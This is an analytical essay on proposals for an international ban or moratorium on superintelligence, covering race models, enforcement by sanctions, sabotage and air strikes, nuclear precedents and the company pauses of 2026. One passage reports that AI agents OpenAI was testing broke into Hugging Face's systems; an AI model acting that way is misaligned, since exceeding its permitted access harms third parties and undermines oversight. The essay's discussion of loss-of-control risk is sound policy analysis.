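Abraham and colleagues provide the main opposing model, but they disagree less than their report's title suggests. They find that countries will probably speed up when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the perceived risk is greater, countries may still speed up, but cooperation becomes more stable. Their basic model also assumes that one of two countries will develop general AI, and covers only whether each chooses a normal or a faster pace. It is therefore a better guide to whether countries would cut corners than to whether they would obey a ban. Philip Root's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial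 General Intelligence* (2026), also for RAND, adds accumulating risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow for one country being ahead and for uncertainty about whether anyone can build superintelligence at all. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, racing carries a 15% chance of disaster, a figure they base on surveys of AI researchers, and pausing carries none. They measure the cost of a disaster in multiples of the value of a safe win. Their formulas give these results:

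| Situation | Mutual restraint can hold if a disaster costs at least | Both sides hold back whatever the other does if it costs at least |
|---|---|---|
| Even race, winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| The same, with more uncertainty about the technology | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Even race, loser keeps 30% of the value | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| One side has an 80% chance of winning, winner takes everything | 3.1 | 14.8 |

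Between the two thresholds, the outcome usually depends on trust. Restraint is easier if the winner shares the benefits of AI with the loser, and harder if one side has a lead, because the side that is behind has the most to gain by cutting corners. If the leader has a 90% chance of winning and a disaster would be twice as bad as winning would be good, the leader will hold back regardless of what its rival does, but the rival will still race. A treaty between unequal powers therefore has to offer something to the weaker one.

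The "pause" in the model is a successful but temporary moratorium, and one side still reaches superintelligence safely in the end. Under a permanent ban, both sides would give up superintelligence altogether, so each would have more to gain by cheating than in the model.

These models mostly share the same logic but differ in how much danger they assume leaders see, and the evidence on that is mixed. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are taking the danger more seriously, citing warnings from experts, new safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety. But President Trump rescinded that order in January 2025 (Koonin), and by September 2026 he was declaring, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues).

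In a stag hunt, a false belief that the other side is racing is enough to start a race. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is trying to reach superintelligence first, and they think American technology companies have encouraged the belief that it is. Opponents of a moratorium point to Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion in investment. A company's plan is weak evidence of its government's intentions, but a nervous rival may mistake one for the other.

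### More actors and more years

All these games have two players. Roussel and colleagues defend this simplification by arguing that few countries have the necessary computing power and talent, but they expect that more players would make restraint harder.

One reason is the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several groups could each build a dangerous system, and each honestly tries to judge whether its own would be safe. One group that gets this wrong is enough to cause a disaster, so the outcome depends on the most optimistic group, not the typical one. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding to go ahead, the chance that at least one does so is 23% with five groups and 64% with twenty, even if none of them is greedy or reckless. Rendall and colleagues warn that AI development may follow this pattern, with the least cautious developer deciding for everyone.

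In practice the groups would often be right or wrong together, because AI researchers read the same papers and use similar safety tests. If all twenty groups always reached the same conclusion, the chance of a mistake would still be 5%. A group would also have good reason to reconsider an idea if it knew that the nineteen others had rejected it. Secrecy makes this harder, because a covert project cannot ask outsiders for their opinion.

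A ban also has to hold year after year. If the chance that at least one violation succeeds is *v* each year, the chance that none succeeds in *t* years is (1 − *v*)^*t*.

| Yearly chance that a violation succeeds | No success in 10 years | In 20 years | In 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 82% | 67% | 55% |
| 5% | 60% | 36% | 21% |

A ban that looks reliable in any one year may therefore be more likely than not to fail within a generation. This is a strong objection to a permanent ban but a much weaker one to a ten-year moratorium.

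The formula assumes that the chance of a successful violation stays the same each year and that each year is independent of the others, but neither is likely. Better algorithms would make cheating easier over time. If the yearly chance started at 1% and rose by one percentage point a year, the ban would have a 57% chance of lasting ten years, compared with 90% if the yearly chance stayed at 1%. One violation could also encourage others, since a state that discovers a partner has cheated will probably start its own project.

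Other considerations make the formula too pessimistic. Nobody knows the true rate of failure, and several quiet years would be evidence that it is low. Suppose the ban is equally likely to work perfectly or to have a 10% chance of failing each year. The risk in the first year is 5%, but the chance of the ban lasting ten years is 67%, compared with 60% if the risk stayed at 5% every year. A failed attempt to break the ban may also lead governments to improve their inspections.

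The yearly chance depends mostly on how many actors could succeed. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that counted 72 projects aiming to build general AI in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed concerns about safety. Most of these projects had far fewer resources than today's leading companies. Katzke and Futerman think the first superintelligence would need so many resources that only rich states with AI companies, data centres and chip factories could build it. They name the United States with its allies, and possibly China. Most of the leading companies are in those countries, so if their governments sincerely supported a ban, few independent actors would be able to break it at first.

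The number of potential violators would grow as better algorithms made it possible to do the training on small, undeclared clusters. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy warned in 2018 against assuming that small groups would always lack the resources. They compared such groups to hackers, who may act out of ideology, curiosity or a desire for notoriety. People like that may not weigh a gain against a penalty at all, so the deterrence condition is of little use in working out how to stop them.

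## What could be done to violators, and at what cost

Catching a violator achieves little unless other governments respond. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem about nuclear disarmament in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?". A government thinking of cheating will consider both whether others would notice and what they would do about it. Critics of a ban mostly assume that no acceptable penalty could outweigh the gains from general AI.

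If a company's own government supports the ban, police can enter the building, cut the power and arrest the managers within hours. States, and companies that a state protects, are much harder to punish.

Responses to a state that violates the ban differ in speed as well as severity. By the earlier estimates, 1,000 chips could exceed the MIRI draft's cap in about a month, and 100,000 could finish a frontier-sized run in 145 days. The response times in this table are rough guesses, meant for comparison with those figures.

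| Response | Who decides | Time before it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing the evidence | any government that has it, or the inspectorate | days |
| Refusing to sell chips | the countries that make them | years, because old chips keep working |
| Economic sanctions | the UN Security Council, or states acting on their own | months to years |
| Cyber sabotage | one government, in secret | hours if it already has access, otherwise months |
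| Air strikes | one government or a coalition | days to weeks |

### Exposure, chips and sanctions

The MIRI draft gives a state that receives a complaint 36 hours to acknowledge it and five days to explain itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows ten days, and Scher and colleagues think even five may be too long. If the Executive Council then finds a violation, it can order closer monitoring, make the state give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend force.

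At first the Council would consist only of the United States and China, so either could probably block a finding against itself. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids this with a 15-member council that decides by majority. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. The other members might still be afraid to enforce a decision against a nuclear power.

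Publishing the evidence is the mildest response. It could ruin a company that needs customers and staff, and it would embarrass a small state that depends on foreign investment. A nuclear power might deny everything, but exposure would still hurt it, because its rival would have less reason to keep holding back. If both would rather have mutual restraint than a race, as Katzke and Futerman believe, losing the other's restraint is a serious penalty that requires no vote, but it also ends the ban.

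Cutting off chip supplies hurts a state that imports them, but only after a delay. A country with 100,000 chips in its own data centres can finish a training run without buying more. Export controls therefore limit what a small state can attempt several years later, but do little against a violator that stockpiled chips first. They would also have less effect on China, which makes some of its own AI chips.

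Scher and colleagues describe three ways to make a violator lose its computing power on the day other members act. American and Chinese officials could install switches in each other's clusters that would permanently disable the chips. Manufacturers could build new chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their permission. Members could also put their main data centres in third countries, which could seize them. Any of these would greatly change a violator's calculation. But today's chips are not secure enough to stop a determined government from bypassing such locks, and few governments would want a rival to control machines that their hospitals and banks rely on. The drafters left all three out of their text.

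Economic sanctions can severely damage a small trading state or a company that needs foreign banks. The Security Council can make them binding on every country, but any of its five permanent members, all nuclear powers, can veto them. States can also impose sanctions on their own. Sanctions on an economy as large as China's or America's would hurt the countries imposing them almost as much as the target, and a training run would probably finish before the shortages became serious.

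### Deterrence by sabotage

Sabotage is faster than sanctions, and a government can order it in secret. Against a nuclear power it is also a more credible threat, because the attacker can deny responsibility and the great powers already break into one another's computers. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites as precedents the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. However, Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons, and North Korea had only a few.

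In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let a rival gain dominance through AI without trying to stop it. A threatened power would begin with espionage and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb the rival's data centres if nothing else worked. Each side would know this and would hold back. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country could try to protect its data centres by burying them, but that would be slow and expensive. Hendrycks and his co-authors think a moratorium would be ineffective without a threat of force.

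MAIM needs no treaty, so it could restrain states that would never sign a ban. It has drawn a lot of criticism, and *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) replies to much of it.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND object that a state whose project is wrecked ends up where it would have been if it had stopped voluntarily, so it might as well try. Under the deterrence condition from the previous section, if superintelligence is worth 100 to a state and a wrecked project wastes 5, other states can deter it only if they would stop more than 95% of attempts. If sanctions or damage add another 40 to its losses, stopping 69% is enough. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that sabotage is useful even against a state that is not deterred, because the state would have to spend money and time protecting its project, and its refusal to explain itself would reveal its intentions.

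*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of the RAND critique, goes further and argues that the threat "just isn't credible" because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that this problem will grow. If laboratories became very resistant to hackers and saboteurs, perhaps with help from AI, missiles would be the only way left to attack them, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to agree not to harden their projects in this way. That would be a strange request to make of a government worried about spies, since many defences against sabotage also prevent theft.

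Critics also disagree with Hendrycks about how quickly a violation could lead to superintelligence. He and Khoja would set the main red line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research done entirely by AI systems. David Abecassis, who helped draft the MIRI agreement, thinks this might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years. If they are right, sabotage and air strikes could work in time, though sanctions might not. If Abecassis is right, only sabotage prepared in advance would help, and the red line would have to be set at a much earlier stage.

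Governments also have to be able to tell when a rival crosses a red line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that watching a rival's progress is harder than the proposal assumes. A government with too little information may attack too late, or attack a project that was no threat. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that poor information makes war more likely, but they think this would be true of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They also acknowledge that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging its rivals or stealing their models.

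This is a fair argument for preferring MAIM to an unrestricted race, but a weaker one for preferring it to a verified ban, under which inspectors would supply some of the missing information. Hendrycks and Khoja seem to agree, since they describe deterrence as a route towards agreements with verification and hope that MAIM will hold for "some years". Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, instead propose making the AI industry more resilient, so that the United States could deter conflict without disrupting its own progress. A country cannot easily follow both plans, because MAIM works only while everyone's AI projects remain vulnerable.

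### Force against data centres

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the best-known case for force in an essay for *Time* in March 2023. He called for an indefinite worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that states should be willing to "destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even in a country outside the agreement, and should accept some risk of nuclear war to prevent such runs. Many readers were appalled, and some thought he was encouraging violence. Yudkowsky replied that he meant lawful force by states, which anyone could avoid by obeying the rules, and that he opposed attacks by individuals.

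The MIRI draft treaty would similarly let any member take "Protective Actions" if it had "credible evidence" that someone was building superintelligence or was about to start. These actions include cyber sabotage, the seizure of chips and military attacks on AI hardware. The target could be another member or a state outside the agreement. Except in an emergency, the member acting would first have to try milder measures, such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the Security Council. It would have to limit harm to civilians where practical, publish its reasons and its conditions for stopping, and take no territory. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

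These rules combine oddly with the rules on inspection. The United States could not inspect a suspicious Chinese site without China's consent, but it could bomb the site based on its own reading of the evidence. The Executive Council would review the attack only afterwards. If the Council decided by consensus, as it does on inspections, an attacker with a seat could block any finding against itself.

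Scher and colleagues want the threat in writing because they think a clear threat deters better and written limits make abuse less likely. They base the threat on the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. But that article refers to an armed attack, and many lawyers would deny that training a computer model is one.

Force is credible against a small state without powerful allies. It is less credible against a nuclear power, because the attacker would be risking its own cities, but Katzke and Futerman explain why a government might attack anyway. If it expected a rival's superintelligence to destroy its own nuclear deterrent, it might judge that a limited strike could stay limited, since the victim would also want to avoid a nuclear exchange. The attacker could use cyberattacks or conventional weapons, which would seem less likely to provoke full retaliation. The option of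 a limited strike makes the threat more believable but also more dangerous, because avoiding escalation depends on both governments judging correctly how much the other will tolerate.

Whether such an attack could be justified depends mainly on how dangerous the project is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a strike has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war and is certain to stop the project. If the attacker considers nuclear war as bad as losing control of a superintelligence, the strike makes sense only if the project has more than a 2% chance of causing that loss of control. If half of all suspected projects are harmless, the rest must carry a risk above 4%. Yudkowsky thinks the risk is far higher. A president who puts it at 1% would not order the strike, and a violator who knew this would not be deterred.

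### What the nuclear record shows

Governments have tried most of these measures against states that wanted nuclear weapons. The results are better than critics of arms control often suggest, but they wouldn't reassure anyone who thinks a single superintelligence could be fatal.

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited its declared sites and reported no diversion of nuclear material. They had little practical power to look anywhere else. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much wider powers found a large secret effort to enrich uranium, part of it in the same complex the earlier inspectors had been visiting. In 1997 the IAEA approved a model agreement under which states let inspectors search for undeclared material, and the MIRI draft would allow similar searches from the start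 through challenge inspections. But only military defeat had forced Iraq to accept the wider inspections, and the United States and Britain bombed it again in 1998 after it stopped cooperating.

North Korea was caught much earlier in its programme and still got the bomb. The IAEA demanded a special inspection in 1993, after intelligence suggested that the country had produced undeclared plutonium. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The United States considered bombing its main nuclear site in 1994. North Korea was small and poor and had no nuclear weapons, but it deterred an attack because its artillery could reach Seoul, the South Korean capital, and a war might have devastated the city. An agreement that year froze the plutonium programme for a while, but North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. Years of UN sanctions have not made it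 give up its weapons.

The MIRI draft sets harsh terms for withdrawal to prevent a repetition. A state would have to give 12 months' notice, then destroy or hand over its covered chip clusters and chip-making equipment. Other countries could still use force against it afterwards if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues admit that these terms go beyond the precedents they found. A small state might comply, but it is hard to imagine the United States or China doing so, and a state that was leaving in order to race would have a strong reason to skip the notice period.

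Iran shows how long enforcement can continue without settling anything. The Security Council first imposed sanctions over its nuclear programme in 2006. By 2010 Stuxnet, a computer worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel, had destroyed many of Iran's uranium centrifuges. In 2015 Iran accepted limits on its programme in return for relief from most sanctions. American negotiators wanted those limits to keep Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb. The United States abandoned the deal in 2018, and Iran went far beyond the limits. In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed its nuclear sites. UN sanctions returned that September, and inspectors could no longer verify what had happened to about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. At the end of 2025 Iran still had no known bomb, but outsiders knew less about its programme than they had ten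 years before.

Despite these failures, few countries have nuclear weapons. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have them in the 1970s, but only nine do today. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it. Penalties do not fully explain the low number, because many countries that could have built a bomb felt safe under American or Soviet protection. Still, the record does not support the claim that states always acquire a decisive weapon when they can.

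Large AI projects are in some ways easier to police than nuclear ones. Iran put an enrichment plant inside a mountain, but a frontier data centre would be harder to hide because it uses far more electricity and gives off heat that is hard to conceal. Far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can mine uranium. A half-trained model also gives its owner no protection, so an attacker need not fear the AI itself until the project succeeds.

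The nuclear powers enforced the non-proliferation treaty mainly against weaker countries. An AI ban would be much harder to enforce because the countries most able to cheat would be in charge of enforcing it. There may also be less time to respond. The 2015 deal was meant to give the world a year's warning, but a country that threw out its inspectors and already had 100,000 working chips might complete a training run in less than five months. Scher and colleagues considered requiring states to destroy their chips and shut the factories, which might extend the warning to a decade or more. They decided that this would cost too much and that good monitoring made it unnecessary.

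Bombing is also less final against AI than against a nuclear programme. Destroyed centrifuges take years to replace, but a finished model can survive on a portable drive after its data centre has burned down. The sister treaty draft describes one superintelligence outside the treaty as comparable in danger to a mass thermonuclear exchange. By that assessment, an AI ban might not survive a single failure, whereas the non-proliferation regime has survived four.

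### The cost at home

Some opponents worry more that enforcement would succeed by making governments too powerful than that it would fail. In 2023 the AI researcher Nora Belrose warned that the global government needed to enforce a long ban would greatly increase the risk of permanent tyranny. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who helped draft the MIRI agreement) thought that an indefinite pause would probably need a worldwide police state. Their reasoning starts from the difficulty of detecting violations. If researchers can move to lenient countries, every country has to comply, and if better algorithms eventually let people build general AI on home computers, someone has to monitor those too.

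Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Solutions for the AI Safety Problem*, argue that a UN agency modelled on the IAEA would need much tighter and swifter control than the IAEA has. It would be "functionally equivalent to a world government", even if its only task was to contain AI, and it might need cyber or even nuclear weapons. They see almost no chance of support for such a body without a spectacular accident first. They also mention a looser arrangement, in which the most developed countries adopt a ban and military coalitions impose it on small rogue states, as in the Iraq war of 2003. That war is a poor precedent, because the invaders were looking for weapons that Iraq no longer had.

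The MIRI draft does not create a world government in this sense, because its inspectorate would have no army and member countries would use force under their own command. But the United States and China would control most of the important decisions, and a citizen of Brazil or Nigeria might not find that much better than a world government.

Ben Goertzel, co-author of the 2012 argument about a Sputnik moment, proposed using an AI as the enforcer. His "AI Nanny" would be somewhat more intelligent than people, have access to surveillance around the world, and prevent anyone from building more powerful AI until humanity understood the risks better. Turchin and Denkenberger describe it as a global control system that does not improve itself, and suggest that a superpower or an international project might build one. The Nanny would remove the need to find enough inspectors, and it could react faster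 than any council. But its builders would first have to create general AI, which the ban forbids, and be sure that they could control it. Anyone who knew how to do that would have much less need of a ban. Whoever gave the Nanny its instructions would also have more power than any government has had.

The usual reply to the fear of a police state is that enforcement would affect very few people. The MIRI draft would not monitor the hardware of anyone with 16 advanced chips or fewer, such as a student with a gaming computer. Nuclear inspection already works this way. The IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on equipment around the world, and most people never encounter them. The rules on research are more intrusive, but they would apply to perhaps only tens of thousands of specialists.

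Scher and colleagues concede that a government could abuse lists of researchers and central control of computing. They propose narrow legal powers, transparency and joint control by several countries. They also argue that the alternative is worse for liberty, because one to ten people might end up controlling the first superintelligence. This argument is persuasive only to readers who think that superintelligence is coming soon and that somebody could control it. A reader who expects slower progress would be accepting new surveillance powers to prevent a concentration of power that might never occur.

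The reply about a few large facilities is convincing for the early years of a ban, but less so as the computing power needed for a dangerous system falls. Matthew Barnett thought that ordinary institutions might manage a pause of about fifty years by steadily tightening regulation, but that a thousand-year pause would require something more drastic. His estimate of fifty years may be too generous if algorithms keep improving at close to recent rates. Governments would then have to choose between searching private homes and letting the ban lapse. Scher and colleagues have in effect ruled out the searches, since they think it would be wrong to monitor ordinary people's computers. Their agreement can therefore remain tolerable only while its restrictions on research keep dangerous AI out of reach of those computers.

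## How well agreement on restraint has held

A government needs fewer inspectors and threats if the people it regulates want to hold back. Critics argue that this willingness will not last. Koonin thinks it will fade because AI has so many beneficiaries, and because states have drifted away from their promises on greenhouse gases.

Social consensus, or the willingness to hold back, includes researchers' professional norms about which experiments are acceptable, companies' pledges, voters' opinions and governments' policies. Any of these can weaken while the others hold.

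### How restraint weakens

The drawbacks of restraint are immediate, but the harm it is meant to prevent might never have happened. A company that delays a model may lose customers within months, and if the delay averts a disaster, nobody can prove that it did.

Professional norms work through reputation, since a scientist who breaks them may lose grants, publications and colleagues. These norms weaken when someone breaks them and prospers, or when the work moves to employers who don't care what other scientists think.

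Company pledges are easier to abandon, because a company can rewrite its own promise, and whether it keeps that promise can depend on what its rivals do. The sociologist Mark Granovetter described in 1978 how this kind of dependence can let one member's action set off a chain of others in a group. Suppose five companies have paused. Company A will resume whatever happens, B will resume once one rival has, C once two have, D once three have and E once four have. When A resumes, B follows, then C, D and E. But if B would wait for two rivals to resume, only A would leave the pause. Two industries with almost the same attitudes can therefore behave very differently.

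Public attention rises after a frightening event and then falls, and exaggerated warnings can speed the fall. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, wrote that some of the least sensible voices had dominated the alarm about AI in 2023 and 2024, and that a backlash had been inevitable.

Government policy changes with elections, and the firms it affects lobby. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it. The next year, investors and technology executives put more than $100 million into a political fund called Leading the Future, which opposes candidates who favour strict regulation of AI. One of its main backers was Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president.

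### Whether history has a comparable case

Goertzel and Pitt argued that history offers few good examples of an advanced economy showing the restraint a ban would need, which is to slow a vaguely defined technology with obvious benefits across many industries because of speculative long-term risks. They counted nuclear power as a partial exception, but thought it differed from AI because its economic benefit was modest and confined to one sector, everyone knew what a reactor was, and the risks were immediate.

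The closest precedent may be the pause in recombinant DNA research. By the early 1970s biologists could splice genes from one organism into another, and some feared that a bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. In July 1974 leading scientists headed by Paul Berg of Stanford asked colleagues everywhere to put off certain experiments. As far as anyone knows, they all complied. In February 1975 about 140 people met at Asilomar, in California, and replaced the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments.

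Commercial competition soon tested those rules. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, which was racing others to copy the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that federal officials had not yet approved. The team later said that it had destroyed the results and started again. As the years passed without an accident, the American government relaxed the rules. That was sensible if scientists had overestimated the danger, but the lack of accidents could also have been luck.

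Like general AI, recombinant DNA was a broad technology with speculative risks. But the pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. The field was small, most of its members depended on public grants, and no company yet sold anything made with the technique. The scientists also expected to resume the experiments. Asilomar is therefore good evidence that researchers can stop for a few months, but little evidence about whether an industry would stop for years.

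Restraint on human cloning has lasted much longer. Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep, in 1997, and many countries soon outlawed cloning people. Negotiations on a worldwide treaty failed because states disagreed about cloning embryos for medical research, so the UN General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration instead in 2005. Still, nobody has credibly claimed to have cloned a person, although Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned monkeys by a similar method. People give up very little by holding back, since few want a cloned child and the technique fails so often that most doctors would refuse to try it.

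Editing the genes of human embryos tempts people more, since it might prevent inherited disease. In 2015 the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Three years later the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Several American scientists had known of his plans, but none had warned the public.

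Scientists around the world quickly condemned He Jiankui's embryo editing, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such experiments a specific crime. No rush of imitators followed. So one open violation doesn't always lead others to abandon restraint, at least when the violator gains nothing from it. But a company that built general AI despite a ban might gain a great deal. Even the norm against embryo editing now faces commercial pressure. In 2025 an American start-up called Preventive said it had raised about $30 million to study how to edit embryos safely.

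Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar, has listed dozens of technologies that governments or companies delayed or abandoned. Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union all gave up radiological weapons, known as "death dust", even though an attempt to ban them by treaty had failed. The Soviet Union cancelled a national computer network that might have become an early internet. Most of the states that started or considered nuclear weapons programmes dropped them. Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because weapons that were built are much better known than those that weren't. People also tend to assume afterwards that an abandoned technology could never have worked.

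In many of Maas's cases, restraint had little to do with fear of the technology. Governments dropped some projects because of cost and others because of bureaucratic rivalry. Maas also acknowledges that AI lacks several features that made restraint easier. Abandoned projects often needed years of work before they produced anything useful, and a single institution often controlled them. AI earns money at every stage, and many companies develop it.

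Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, has gathered examples of what she calls resisted technological temptations, including geoengineering, genetically modified food and much medical research. American regulators blocked human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed about half a million people a year worldwide. This is strong evidence that large benefits do not always override caution. However, the people who would have gained from a strep vaccine were mostly poor and scattered, and no rival government was likely to become more powerful by making it first.

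Nuclear power and genetically modified crops are better tests of Goertzel and Pitt's claim. In the 1970s many people expected nuclear power to supply much of America's electricity, so its benefit looked modest only in hindsight. Yet no American reactor ordered after 1978 came into service until 2023. The European Union approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004, largely for fear of long-term effects that scientists had not demonstrated. Farmers in the Americas kept planting them, and Europe imported the harvest as animal feed.

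| Case | How clear the definition was | Near-term benefit given up | How long restraint held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some recombinant-DNA experiments | fairly clear | small | about seven months, then years of rules |
| Cloning people | clear | very small | almost 30 years |
| Pregnancies from edited embryos | clear | small | one known group of violations, disclosed in 2018 |
| New American reactors | clear | large, in one sector | about 45 years |
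| New modified crops in Europe | fairly clear | moderate, in one sector | about six years |

None of these cases combines a vague definition with large benefits across the economy, so Goertzel and Pitt's claim still holds in a narrow form. But this is weak evidence about AI, because few technologies have ever met their description and hardly anyone has tried to stop one. Under a simple statistical rule that assumes no other knowledge, something that has happened *s* times in *n* trials has a chance of (*s* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2) of happening next time. If the only comparable technologies were electricity, the computer and the internet, and nobody restrained any of them, the rule gives restraint a one-in-five chance next time, which is discouraging for supporters of a ban but far from proving that one would fail.

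### From the pause letter to "pacing"

The first large public call to stop AI development came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter. The institute asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people signed the letter, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk. No major laboratory announced a pause in response, and Musk launched his own AI company that year. Governments reacted in November, when twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, signed a declaration about the dangers of frontier AI, but the declaration did not require anyone to slow down.

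In October 2025 the institute published a shorter statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. The new request was narrower because it covered only superintelligence, but more demanding because it set no end date.

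In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the best-known company pledge, less than two and a half years after making it. The company had promised in 2023 to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Granovetter's terms, Anthropic had made its restraint depend on what its rivals did.

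Four months later Anthropic called for restraint again, more cautiously. It wrote that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt AI development, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The day before, OpenAI had argued that democratic governments should decide the rules, not companies acting alone. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed to sell shares to the public days before the call. The timing doesn't prove a motive, but a rival country could easily read the warning as marketing.

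The open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, whose language Fortune (2026) called careful and slightly vague, followed in July. The letter said the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the American government to support an international effort to develop them. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers within a jurisdiction may build AI above a given level of ability. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for the means to slow down later rather than the immediate pause that the 2023 letter had demanded.

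Governments had already shown they could hold back finished models. Anthropic suspended two of its models for several weeks that summer to comply with American export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of another, as Fortune reported. Those restrictions limited who could use the models but did not stop the companies from training new ones. Agreement also played little part, since the companies had no choice.

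### The pauses of 2026

The companies began to limit their own training after a serious incident in July, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it had stopped one kind of training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

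In September Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI's growing ability to help build its successors had sharply accelerated progress since the summer, and that a swarm like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He stressed that pacing did not mean halting training, and proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company, limits agreed between companies and democratic governments, and an attempt at coordination with authoritarian states.

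Anthropic immediately promised to give evaluators full employee-like access, and OpenAI followed. Later that year, thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* complained that neither company was providing this access, partly because each had trade secrets to protect. This is an early example of companies doing less than they pledged once they had to carry it out.

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models. It later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost" and that it made such decisions without knowing whether rivals followed similar standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). An earlier proposal, *Coordinated Pausing*, was meant to solve this problem. If a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop certain work. Other developers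 would hear about it and stop related work, and all would resume only after meeting safety thresholds. The simplest version relies on public pressure alone. In 2026 the companies mostly paused separately, on terms they set themselves.

Governments took up the subject in the same weeks. At the United Nations, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control, and Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing". Responding for the Future of Life Institute, Aguirre (2026) welcomed these calls but wanted countries to license AI development and halt research into AI that improves itself. At the same meeting, President Trump rejected any international scheme for governing AI. A week later he and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls and outside auditors. No court can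 enforce the accord, which the Associated Press described as an agreement to "self-police".

Trump had also agreed with China's president, Xi Jinping, to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The agreement included a channel for reporting incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). Before the November meeting in Shenzhen, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, listed the dialogue's aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*). He did not list a limit on what either side could build. The dialogue might still make a later agreement easier, because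 the incident channel and shared tests would give officials some practice in working together.

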